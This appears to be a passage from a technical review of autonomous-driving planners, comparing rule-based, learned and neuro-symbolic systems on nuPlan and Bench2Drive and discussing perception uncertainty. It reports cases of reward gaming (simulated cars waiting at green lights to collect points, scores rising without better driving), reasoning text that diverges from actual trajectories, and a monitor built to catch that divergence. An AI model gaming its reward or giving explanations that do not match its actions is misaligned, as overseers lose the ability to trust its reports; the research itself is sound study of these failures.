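AutoVLA's text usually agrees with its trajectory, but deleting the text affects the trajectory more than changing its meaning does. One explanation is that the text and trajectory both come from the same interpretation of the images. Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to changes in the stated decision, which moved its path by an extra 0.64 metres on average, enough to matter beside a parked car. But its paths ended on the stated side less than half the time. This measure may miss small movements in the stated direction, because a path nudged to the right on a left-hand bend can still end on the left.

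*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, but removing data on the car's own motion and the navigation instruction lowered them a lot. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked models which objects in a scene affected the self-driving car and what would happen if the scene changed. Across models, answer accuracy had no statistical relation to trajectory accuracy.

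The reasoning text does have some use. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 in closed-loop simulation on 300 scenes. The model passed 243 scenes without its reasoning and 252 with it, a modest difference given one run per scene. It passed 262 when a small learned controller adjusted the text's influence at each step of producing the trajectory, which suggests that following the text fully is sometimes a mistake.

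Training that improves a planner's driving may not improve its explanations. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. It studies a monitor that checks, while the car is driving, whether the trajectory follows the model's written reasoning.

### Training on the reasoning of rule-based planners

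The written explanations in VLA training data usually come from people or other models that describe a drive after the fact. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its explanations from rule-based planners, whose intermediate steps produced the trajectory.

The researchers used three such planners in simulation. The first follows the car ahead by adjusting its acceleration to the gap and the closing speed. The second adds rules for changing lanes. The third generates several candidate trajectories, removes unsafe ones and scores the rest. For each type of scenario, the researchers chose the planner that drove best. While it drove, they recorded which constraints were active, which options it rejected and what it selected. They then rewrote each record in a common form with four parts: the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision. A language model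 with 4 billion parameters learned to produce this text, and then the trajectory, from camera images.

| Training text | Average error at 3 s, three cameras | Miss rate, three cameras | Average error at 3 s, eight cameras | Miss rate, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 8.30% | 0.54 | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 | 6.90% | 0.27 | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 | 6.40% | 0.26 | 5.99% |

The error is the average distance from the reference trajectory, and the miss rate is the share of trajectories whose error exceeds a fixed limit. Most of the gain came with the concise text, which describes what the planner decided. Adding an explanation of how it rejected the alternatives helped a little more, but made outputs longer and driving decisions slower.

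The reference trajectories came from the same rule-based planners that supplied the training text, so the test measures agreement with those planners. A model that copied their mistakes perfectly would get a perfect score, so the choice of planners matters a lot. When the only teacher was the lane-changing planner, which is weak at turns and junctions, the three-camera miss rate rose to 30%. The test was also open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the model can recover from its own errors.

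Gao and colleagues argue that the reasoning is tied to the motion by construction, which is true of the training examples. But the trained model is a neural network that learned to produce both, so it could still output "yield" with a trajectory that drives on. Editing the model's text, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models, would show how much the trajectory depends on the text.

### A logic solver inside a neural planner

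NS-Plan, the system that Wei and AbdAlmageed built with answer set programming (ASP), runs its reasoning while the car is driving. Perception first converts each detected object into a fact with its type, distance, speed, heading, relative position and estimated time to collision. A language model, Qwen3, reads these facts and proposes three to six rules for the current scene. Each rule suggests a manoeuvre, a target speed and a reason. At a green light with a pedestrian in the road, two of them might look like this in simplified form:

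```
suggestion(keep_lane, normal, compliance) :- light(green).
suggestion(yield, zero, emergency) :- pedestrian(P), in_road(P).
```

The language model must choose from nine manoeuvres and six target speeds, such as `creep`, `slow` and `normal`. A checker looks for formatting errors and contradictions, and returns faulty rules to the model with an error message until they pass. The ASP solver then combines the suggestions with a fixed set of safety rules. Emergencies outrank safety precautions, which outrank legal compliance and efficiency. Here the solver would choose `yield` and `zero`.

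The next stage has to turn those two words into a trajectory. It uses a vehicle model that treats the car as a bicycle with wheelbase $L$:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}$$

A network predicts the acceleration $a$ and the steering angle $\delta$, and the vehicle model's equations use them to calculate the car's position $(x, y)$, speed $v$ and heading $\psi$ at each moment. The software converts the solver's decision into a list of learned numbers and combines them with the network's internal description of the plan, which affects the shape of the path. It also uses the decision to adjust the starting speed in the vehicle model by a learned amount. For example, an adjustment of −2 metres per second makes a 3-second plan 6 metres shorter if nothing else changes.

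Finally, the network adds a correction for effects that the bicycle model leaves out:

$$\text{trajectory} = \text{vehicle model} + \lambda \tanh(\text{correction})$$

The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so no part of the correction can exceed $\lambda$ in magnitude. Training also includes a term that pushes the network's internal features to agree with the solver's decisions.

Wei and AbdAlmageed compared NS-Plan with MomAD, the learned planner whose planning and training set-up they used, in an open-loop test on 6,019 samples from nuScenes. The average distance from the human trajectory fell from 0.60 to 0.49 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.09% to 0.07%, with a spread of 0.01 percentage points across three training runs. A single sample is about 0.017% of the test set, so the fall in the collision rate reflects very few collisions. The collision rate fell more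 on a subset of turns, from 0.32% to 0.07%, and for plans 4 to 6 seconds ahead, from 1.46% to 0.65%. In the first second, however, it rose from 0.01% to 0.03%, which they attribute partly to the time a decision needs to take effect through the vehicle model.

They also trained versions with only some of the parts, once each:

| Version | Distance from human trajectory | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
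| Baseline | 0.60 m | 0.09% |
| Vehicle model only | 0.58 m | 0.11% |
| ASP only | 0.49 m | 0.11% |
| Both | 0.48 m | 0.08% |

The solver's decisions account for nearly all the improvement in imitating the human driver, but on their own they didn't reduce collisions. Wei and AbdAlmageed conclude that logic and vehicle physics depend on each other. The table is consistent with that, but the collision rates differ by only about twice the spread between training runs, so the versions might rank differently in a second run.

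In closed-loop tests, NS-Plan succeeded on 21.82% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, against 18.11% for MomAD, or about 48 routes against 40. A route counts as a success if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Both rates are far below those of the current leaders. On the same version of the benchmark, *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.45% for a learned model called AutoMoT and 92.73% for AutoMoT inside the paper's own system. NS-Plan's results therefore show that a solver can improve a fairly weak planner, but not whether a strong one would gain as much.

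NS-Plan's comfort score fell slightly, from 51.20 to 49.51. Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute this to abrupt changes of decision, especially when new rules arrive. That is plausible, since symbolic decisions switch abruptly, but the score is a poor guide to comfort. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it mostly measures how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. NS-Plan kept up with surrounding traffic better than MomAD did, so its score may have fallen just because it spent less time stationary.

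### Rules that arrive late, and rules nobody has read

The solver takes 2.46 milliseconds per frame, and the language model takes about 1 second. In the nuScenes test, the language model wrote new rules for every frame, which would be too slow in a moving car. Yu and colleagues regard this gap between slow language-based reasoning and millisecond control as a basic unsolved problem in the field.

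On Bench2Drive, NS-Plan dealt with this by running the language model and the solver at different rates. The model refreshed the rules every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, and the solver applied them to new facts ten times a second. If the new rules failed the check, the system kept the old ones. A car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 18 metres between refreshes. If its current rules mention pedestrians, the car can respond at once when one steps out. Otherwise, it depends on the fixed safety rules and the neural planner until the next refresh.

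Speed is an easier problem to fix than the difficulty of checking the rules. People trust hand-written rules partly because lawyers and engineers can check them before the drive, but NS-Plan's scene rules don't exist until the car is in the scene. Wei and AbdAlmageed say that the checker lets through only logically rigorous and physically safe rules, but a check for format and contradictions can't establish that a rule is safe. For example, "Keep normal speed past a stopped school bus" is well formed and would pass the check unless it contradicted a fixed rule someone had written about school buses.

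The fixed ranking doesn't fully solve this, because the language model also supplies the label that determines each rule's rank. If it labels stopping at a red light as compliance, any suggestion labelled as a safety precaution outranks it, even if the precaution is unnecessary. The system keeps only three things from hand-written logic, which are the list of permitted decisions, the safety rules that people wrote, and a record of which suggestion was chosen. That record comes too late for anyone to approve the rules.

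A language model can also write rules before the car drives. In ROSE-Drive, AI coding agents study records of simulated drives and revise the driving routines from one version to the next. The final code does not change while the car drives, so people can review and test it beforehand.

### Influencing a network or binding its output

Suppose the solver in NS-Plan decides on `emergency_stop`. The decision changes the network's inputs and the starting speed in the vehicle model, and the network has learned from examples what usually follows such a decision. But no later component checks that the trajectory comes to a stop. The rule therefore influences the output but doesn't guarantee that the output follows it, and the same is true of the other training methods in this section.

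| Where the rule acts | If the network's plan would cross the stop line at a red light |
|---|---|
| Reward or training text | Training made such a plan less likely, but the car drives it |
| Learned score (*CLOVER*) | Another candidate wins if the scorer predicts the violation |
| Decision fed to the network (NS-Plan) | The network may adjust the plan or ignore the decision |
| Hard bound or override | The software changes or rejects the plan |

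ROSE-Drive leaves its driving model unchanged. The model normally supplies both steering and speed, but during tasks such as merging or stopping at a sign, a separate routine can set the speed while the model keeps steering. The routine hands control back only after checking that the model can continue, and in merges and crossings it first monitors the model's driving for a while. A safety filter then checks the combined command before the car executes it.

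The increase from 75.45% to 92.73% suggests that such intervention can help even a strong learned planner. But Huang and colleagues developed their first version on that same benchmark, so the figure may overstate how well the system performs. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes they did not use during development, the driving score still rose from 25 to 52.

With a binding rule, the car also has to act on the rule's mistakes. If perception reports a pedestrian who isn't there, a hard bound makes the car brake unnecessarily. NS-Plan's network, which also uses the camera features directly, might slow the car only slightly, but it might also do that when the pedestrian is real.

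## Which drives better in simulation, hand-written rules or learning?

Much of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. In 2023, a planner that used only hand-written rules beat every learned planner in its developers' closed-loop comparison. Some planners trained by reinforcement learning have since matched it, and have beaten it in harder tests. Most planners trained only to imitate human drivers still score lower.

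### How nuPlan scores a drive

A nuPlan scenario starts from a moment in a recording and runs for 15 seconds. The planner receives the map, the route and a list of surrounding objects with their positions, directions and speeds. It outputs a trajectory, which a simulated controller follows. In non-reactive mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if the ego vehicle is in their way. In reactive mode, other vehicles adjust their speed to whatever is ahead of them.

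The closed-loop score for a scenario has this form:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{gates} \times \text{weighted average of the marks}$$

The score covers progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort. It drops to zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, leaves the road, or travels less than a fifth as far as the human driver did, however well it drove otherwise.

The standard test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian, so scoring 0 instead of 100 on one scenario lowers the average by about 0.09 points. Replaying the human drivers' trajectories scores 94 in non-reactive mode but only 80 in reactive mode, because a recorded trajectory stays the same when the other vehicles move differently.

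### PDM-Closed and the 2023 result

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, comes from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $s^*$ the safety margin and $a$ the acceleration limit. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply acceleration fades near the target speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15, $a = 1$ m/s², $\delta = 4$ and a safety margin of 20 metres. It accelerates at about 0.55 m/s² when the gap is 40 metres and brakes at about 3.2 m/s² when the gap is 10 metres.

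IDM alone has one target speed, which Dauner and colleagues found made it either too aggressive or too slow, depending on the scene. PDM-Closed tries several:

1. It searches the map for lanes that follow the route and takes their centre line.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidates by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on the centre line and 1 metre to either side.
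4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate with the same kind of controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses.
5. It scores the results with a formula close to nuPlan's own and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

For example, if a parked car sticks out slightly into the lane, the fast candidate on the centre line hits it in the simulation and scores zero, so a candidate 1 metre to the left can get the highest score. Removing the off-centre candidates lowered the closed-loop score from 92 to 89, and removing the prediction lowered it to 86.

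| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 44 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 92 | 84 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the centre line and the ego vehicle's recent motion. Although it had no information about other road users, it had the best open-loop score in the comparison. In closed loop, it extrapolated its own errors and in one example drove off the road.

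PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with driving. It adds learned corrections to PDM-Closed's trajectory, but only to the part more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score rises from 44 to 84. When the researchers applied the corrections from the start of the trajectory, the closed-loop score fell to 58.

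Dauner and colleagues concluded that rule-based planning generalises better than its critics assume. But they did not test it in unfamiliar towns, and their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, can't change lanes.

### Replacing the simple traffic

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other vehicles also follow IDM. They don't detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, so they ignore a car that is trying to merge and then brake too hard when it does. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced them with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic that predicts every vehicle's next half-second of movement. Over eight seconds, SMART's vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from where the real ones had been, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM's.

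They tested 14 planners, counting the replay of the human drivers as one. The hard set in the table contains 280 scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Standard set, IDM traffic | Standard set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
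| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |

CaRL (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) learned by driving in simulation with a deliberately simple reward. At each step, the car earns the share of the route it has just completed, multiplied by penalty factors for things like speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car can earn nothing more. An older reward gave separate points for driving at the right speed, and cars sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing at a red light earned steady points. Under the simple reward, waiting earns nothing, since points come only from progress along the route, up to a fixed total.

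On the standard set, CaRL and PDM-Closed are effectively tied. Jaeger and colleagues, who developed CaRL, reported a score of 90.6 for it in IDM traffic, below PDM-Closed's 92.1, while Hagedorn and colleagues measured 93 for both. CaRL's two scores differ by about 2 points, which is more than the 1-point gap between the planners in learned traffic.

CaRL leads PDM-Closed by 8 points on the hard set, but the comparison is unfair to PDM-Closed. For each scenario type, the set contains the 20 of 100 candidates on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. This selection doesn't explain why CaRL also beats the other planners there by a wide margin.

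Some of those scenarios are hard only for a planner that can't change lanes. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed to consider neighbouring lanes, search for a new route at every step, reward getting closer to the destination, and relax road and direction rules when the way is blocked. The resulting planner, RAD, scored 80.5 on the hard set in IDM traffic, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. On interPlan, a set of 80 recorded scenes to which researchers added obstacles and extra traffic, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42. RAD has no neural network, but some of its candidate trajectories come from clusters of human driving, so not all of the improvement comes from hand-written rules.

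### Lane changes in dense traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues also used 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, ten at each of three traffic densities. They concluded that rule-based planners get worse gradually, while learned ones fail abruptly beyond a certain point. These are some of the scores in learned traffic:

| Planner | Type | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
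| IDM | Rules | 59 | 58 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| DTPP | Hybrid | 58 | 56 | 24 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 69 | 49 | 29 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 34 | 37 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 21 | 40 | 27 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 35 | 10 | 0 |

PlanCNN fits the claim well. Urban Driver and PDM-Open, two other older learned planners, also score 0 at high density, although Urban Driver already scores 0 at low density. CaRL's score falls steeply but steadily, by 20 points at each step. PlanTF's score rises as traffic gets denser, while the Diffusion Planner's rises and then falls. DTPP, a hybrid planner, has one of the sharpest late drops.

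With ten scenarios per density, a single scenario changing from 100 to 0 moves the average by 10 points. One such change could account for the 7-point gap between IDM and PDM-Closed at high density, and about two could account for CaRL's 17-point deficit to PDM-Closed. Three densities are also too few to locate a tipping point.

The rule-based planners could score highly without changing lanes well. PDM-Closed has no lane-change manoeuvre, so it earned its 46 points by staying in its lane. That is often sensible in dense traffic, where there may be no safe gap, but a real car that never changes lanes will miss its exit.

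There is better evidence that learned planners are sensitive to how the cars around them behave. When learned traffic replaced IDM traffic at high density, the scores of PlanCNN and GC-PGP both fell from 61 to 0, and CaRL's fell from 66 to 29. The rule-based PDM-Closed fell less, from 62 to 46. CaRL had trained with IDM traffic, so it may have relied on other cars behaving that way.

### New cities and new traffic in 2026

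Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, tested whether planners developed on nuPlan could drive in places they had never encountered. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios, many of them crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. None of the planners received any new training. The table gives results with non-reactive traffic:

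| Planner | Val14 score | New-city score | Drives without an at-fault collision | Progress relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 94 | 73 | 89% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 48 | 89% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 37 | 79% | 49% |
| PLUTO | 93 | 37 | 89% | 39% |

PDM-Closed was as safe as CaRL but often got stuck. The Diffusion Planner made about as little progress as PDM-Closed and caused more collisions. With reactive traffic, CaRL still outscored PDM-Closed 70 to 50, but it avoided causing a collision in 84% of its drives, compared with 90% for PDM-Closed.

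The researchers also disturbed the car's steering and acceleration with errors that lasted several steps, as a crosswind might. At the strongest setting on Val14, CaRL scored 87, PDM-Closed 70 and the Diffusion Planner 53. This fits the idea that learning by driving teaches a planner to recover from mistakes, but CaRL was the only planner tested that learned this way. Its reward may also have helped, and Canevaro and colleagues leave separating the effects of the reward and the training method to future work.

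Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a planner this robust. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained one through self-play, in which the same network controls every vehicle. The planner rarely caused collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher in IDM traffic, and more training didn't close the gap. On Val14 it scored 67, against 92 for PDM-Closed. Its reward covered only collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal, so training did little to encourage smooth driving.

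The same self-play planner did better in scenes where cars have to negotiate with each other. Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 highly interactive scenes and 1,000 random ones from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. In IDM traffic, the self-play planner scored 47 to PDM-Closed's 24 on the interactive scenes, but 59 to 64 on the random ones. The simulator had no traffic lights or stop signs, so the test left out some situations where written rules are most useful.

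### Planners that use both

Distelzweig and colleagues then combined the two planners. PDM-Closed drives unless all 15 of its candidates score zero, in which case the learned planner takes over. This hybrid scored 48 on the interactive scenes and 66 on the random ones, in each case slightly more than the better of the two planners alone.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) chooses at every step between trajectories from a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and a learned one, FlowDrive\*, which is trained by imitation and has some hand-written post-processing. A checker rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a hand-written formula picks the better of those that remain. If both fail the check, the car makes an emergency stop.

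On Val14 with reactive traffic, Mosaic scored 94.2, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed and 93.0 for FlowDrive\*. The checker and the competition contributed different things:

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no checker | 92.8 | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with the checker | 92.4 | 17 |
| FlowDrive\* with the checker | 93.4 | 15 |
| Both planners with the checker | 94.2 | 16 |

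The checker prevented most of the collisions, whichever planner was used. Having two planners to choose from raised the score but didn't reduce collisions further.

Hybrids hold some of the highest scores on the standard set, but the margins are small. GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner trained by self-play on a very large scale, scored 93.8 there, and the purely imitation-trained version of FlowDrive scored 85.4. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54, well below RAD's 72. Adding a learned language-based planner to RAD raised its score only to 74.

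Planners that generate trajectories by diffusion, as the Diffusion Planner does, are also improving. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports an average score of 85.6 across six nuPlan settings, compared with 84.5 for PDM-Closed. Two of those settings use the hard set selected from PDM-Closed's failures, and PDM-Closed averages 91.7 on the other four.

The ranking has therefore changed since 2023, but only for some learned planners. On ordinary scenes, PDM-Closed still beats most planners trained only by imitation, while the best planners trained by reinforcement learning match it. In unfamiliar cities, CaRL is clearly ahead of PDM-Closed.

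### The score is also a set of rules

People chose what the nuPlan score measures and what limits it sets. PDM-Closed scores its candidate plans with nearly the same formula as it drives, and CaRL's reward covers much the same things. The Diffusion Planner learned instead to imitate the recorded human drivers. Part of the gap between these planners' scores may therefore come from how closely each one's objective matches the nuPlan score.

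The limits can also penalise good driving. When Canevaro and colleagues applied nuPlan's usual limits to the drivers recorded in their new cities, the drivers scored only about 65, mostly because safe manoeuvres in crowded streets counted as violations. Relaxing several limits, such as cutting the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5, raised the score to about 90. A rule-based planner tuned to the original limits might be too cautious for such streets.

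A planner's score can also rise without any improvement in the aspects of driving that the score omits. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined this on nuPlan and on NAVSIM, whose original formula gives no weight to driving direction. In 42 pairs of NAVSIM trajectories that were alike except that one of each pair drove against the traffic, for 8.8 metres on average, the two versions got almost identical scores. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised one planner's score by 3 to 7 points even though its sharpest changes in acceleration became harsher. The score missed this because its comfort measure records only whether the car stays within a limit.

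Flaws in the scenarios also affect the top scores on the standard set. Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of those scenarios began in a collision or just before one. The other five involved false or unstable detections that nuPlan replayed as real objects. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a near-perfect score on this set, so it is a weak test of how well a planner negotiates with other drivers.

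The simulation barely tests perception. The object lists come from software that processed the recordings after the drive, and they are more precise than those a moving car can produce. They also omit road users whom the recording car never detected. If the simulated car takes a different path from the recording car, it can drive through a space where an undetected cyclist was, and the simulator records no collision. Canevaro and colleagues used drone recordings partly to avoid this problem.

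### Tests with simulated sensors

Testing a planner together with its perception usually requires a simulator that generates new sensor data as the car moves. In the usual cycle, as *FlowSim* (2026) describes it, the driving system processes this data from scratch at each step. This takes a lot of computing, so FlowSim skips the images and directly updates the system's internal representation of the scene, which takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step.

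The sensor-level results for 2026 mostly compare learned planners with each other or with hybrids. On Bench2Drive, the result rose from 75% to 93% when ROSE-Drive added written routines to a learned model, which suggests that rules still help when the input comes from cameras. This doesn't show how a purely rule-based planner would do with the same cameras.

Jaeger and colleagues compared rules with learning in CARLA, giving both planners exact object data instead of camera images. On a set of long routes, the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73 and the learned planner CaRL scored 64. CaRL drove 31% faster on average. PDM-Lite also received advance information about which type of dangerous situation was coming, which a car on a real road could not have, and it had special rules for some of these situations.

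Zhu and colleagues ran learned planners on 288 difficult scenes with rendered camera views, replanning every half-second for four seconds. They compared imitation-trained planners with versions that had further training by reinforcement learning, and moved the car in two ways. In one, a controller followed the planned trajectory using a model of the car's motion. In the other, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan said. Scores run from 0 to 1:

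| Planner | Controller: imitation | Controller: after reinforcement learning | Exact placement: imitation | Exact placement: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| NoRD | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The extra training improved Qwen-Drive and ReCogDrive when the controller was used but did serious harm when it wasn't. With exact placement, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111. In an earlier run of the same kind, most of its plans included slowing down shortly after they began, but each new plan started with a higher speed than the previous one had specified, so the car kept going too fast. The controller may have smoothed out these speed increases, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

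## What goes wrong when a certain rule meets uncertain perception?

A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. If the object in the school bus example is really a yellow delivery van, the car stops for it even though every step of the reasoning is valid.

A detector produces an estimate with a score, but most symbolic layers need a statement that is either on their list of facts or not. Software usually converts the estimate into such a statement by applying a threshold to the score.

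### Losing a pedestrian at the threshold

Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian at a crossing a probability of 0.30, perhaps because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes at dusk. The system records only objects above 0.50, so it leaves the pedestrian off the list of facts it passes to the reasoner. Under the closed-world assumption, the reasoner concludes that nobody is there, and the rule to yield never fires. The reasoner can't take the detector's uncertainty into account because it would receive the same list if the street were empty.

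If the score is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the objects scored at 0.30 are real, the car ignores three real pedestrians in ten such scenes. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would make the car yield to those three, but also to seven false detections.

Engineers often set the confidence threshold by trial. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) tried several values and kept the one that brought a planner's output closest to its output when given the true objects. Removing objects that mattered little to the drive improved the result further, so confidence alone was a poor way to choose which objects to give the planner.

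Detection confidence can also be a poor predictor of danger. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a study of mobile robots, the lowest detection confidence at each step explained 9% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 37%. About 9% of detections had no usable confidence score. The system kept them and treated them as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles. The robots never faced more than two objects at once, so the figures could differ on a busy street.

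*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) also keeps weak detections as possible unknown objects. It then estimates whether resolving the uncertainty would improve the plan, and uses that estimate to decide when to get help from a cloud computer.

### Adding up small doubts

Most rules need several facts at once. Suppose a rule to yield requires that an object is a pedestrian, that it is on the crossing, and that the crossing is on the ego vehicle's route. If each fact is 95% likely and the three are independent, the probability that all are true is

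$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

Each fact easily passes a threshold of 0.50, so the reasoner treats the conclusion as certain even though at least one of the facts is wrong about one time in seven. With ten such facts, the probability that all of them are correct falls to 60%.

Perception errors that share a cause are not independent. Glare from a low sun, for example, can spoil estimates of an object's class, its position and the car's own lane at the same time. If each estimate is 95% likely to be correct, the probability that all three are correct ranges from 85% if the errors never overlap to 95% if they always occur together. For a rule that needs all three facts, the 86% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

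A backup detector helps much less when it fails for the same reasons as the main one. If two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 400. If glare causes all the misses and affects both detectors, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 20. Checking several frames has the same weakness, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

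### Five kinds of error

What an error does to the symbolic layer depends on which part of the rule it affects:

| Error | At the crossing | Effect on the symbolic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The pedestrian isn't on the list | The rule to yield doesn't fire |
| False object | A reflection is on the list as a pedestrian | The rule fires and the car brakes for nothing |
| Wrong class | The pedestrian is on the list as a signpost | The rules for signposts apply |
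| Wrong position | The pedestrian appears half a metre too far away | The decision changes if it was close to a limit |
| Outdated map | A newly painted crossing isn't on the map | The rule doesn't fire, although the detector found the pedestrian |

The harm from misclassifying an object depends on how far apart the correct and assigned classes are in the ontology. All the rules about road users still apply to a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, but none of them apply to a pedestrian labelled as a signpost.

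The effect of a position error depends on the scene. In the earlier Autoware example, the car drives on if the pedestrian is more than 8 seconds from the collision point, which is 11.2 metres at walking pace. Overestimating that distance by half a metre doesn't change the car's decision when the pedestrian is 4.2 metres away, but at 11 metres it makes the car drive on instead of yielding.

Standard accuracy scores don't separate harmless perception errors from harmful ones. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched in the CARLA simulator for perception errors that scored well on the usual metrics but still made a planner break driving rules. They found such errors for both planners they tested. The usual metrics average over many objects and moments, so failing to detect one car for a short time hardly changes the score.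 The errors they found were isolated cases and may be rare in ordinary driving.

### Why a second check can repeat the mistake

Suppose a car's perception system misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and its planner wrongly drives on for one in 100 of the pedestrians detected. A perfect rule checker that uses the same list of detected pedestrians would catch all of the planner's errors, but it can't apply the rule to a pedestrian who isn't on the list. The car would still fail to respond to one pedestrian in 1,000, and better rules would not lower that rate.

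*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) points out that safety models for decision-making can't prevent dangerous driving caused by an object the perception system has missed. For example, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) proof is about the gap between two cars, and the software can only calculate the gap to a car it has detected.

### Attaching probabilities to facts

One remedy is to keep the 0.30 and reason with it. In ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, an engineer can write:

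```
0.30 :: pedestrian.
0.95 :: on_crossing.
must_yield :- pedestrian, on_crossing.
```

The program calculates the probability of every combination of true and false facts, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the conclusion holds. Here it holds in only one, so the probability that the car must yield is $0.30 \times 0.95 = 0.285$.

*Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) explains that a probabilistic logic program combines probabilistic facts, which it assumes are independent, with rules that hold with certainty. An engineer can still represent a shared cause of error, such as glare, by making it a separate fact and writing rules for how it impairs perception, but this covers only the causes that someone anticipated.

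Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use ProbLog to correct a learned driver. In their example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. Their method multiplies the learned probability of each action by its probability of being safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

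$$\text{new}(a) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid a) \times \text{old}(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid a') \times \text{old}(a')}$$

If the driver would otherwise be equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking is always safe, the chance of accelerating falls from 50% to 22%. An ordinary rule-based shield would either forbid accelerating or allow it freely, depending on which side of the threshold the obstacle fell.

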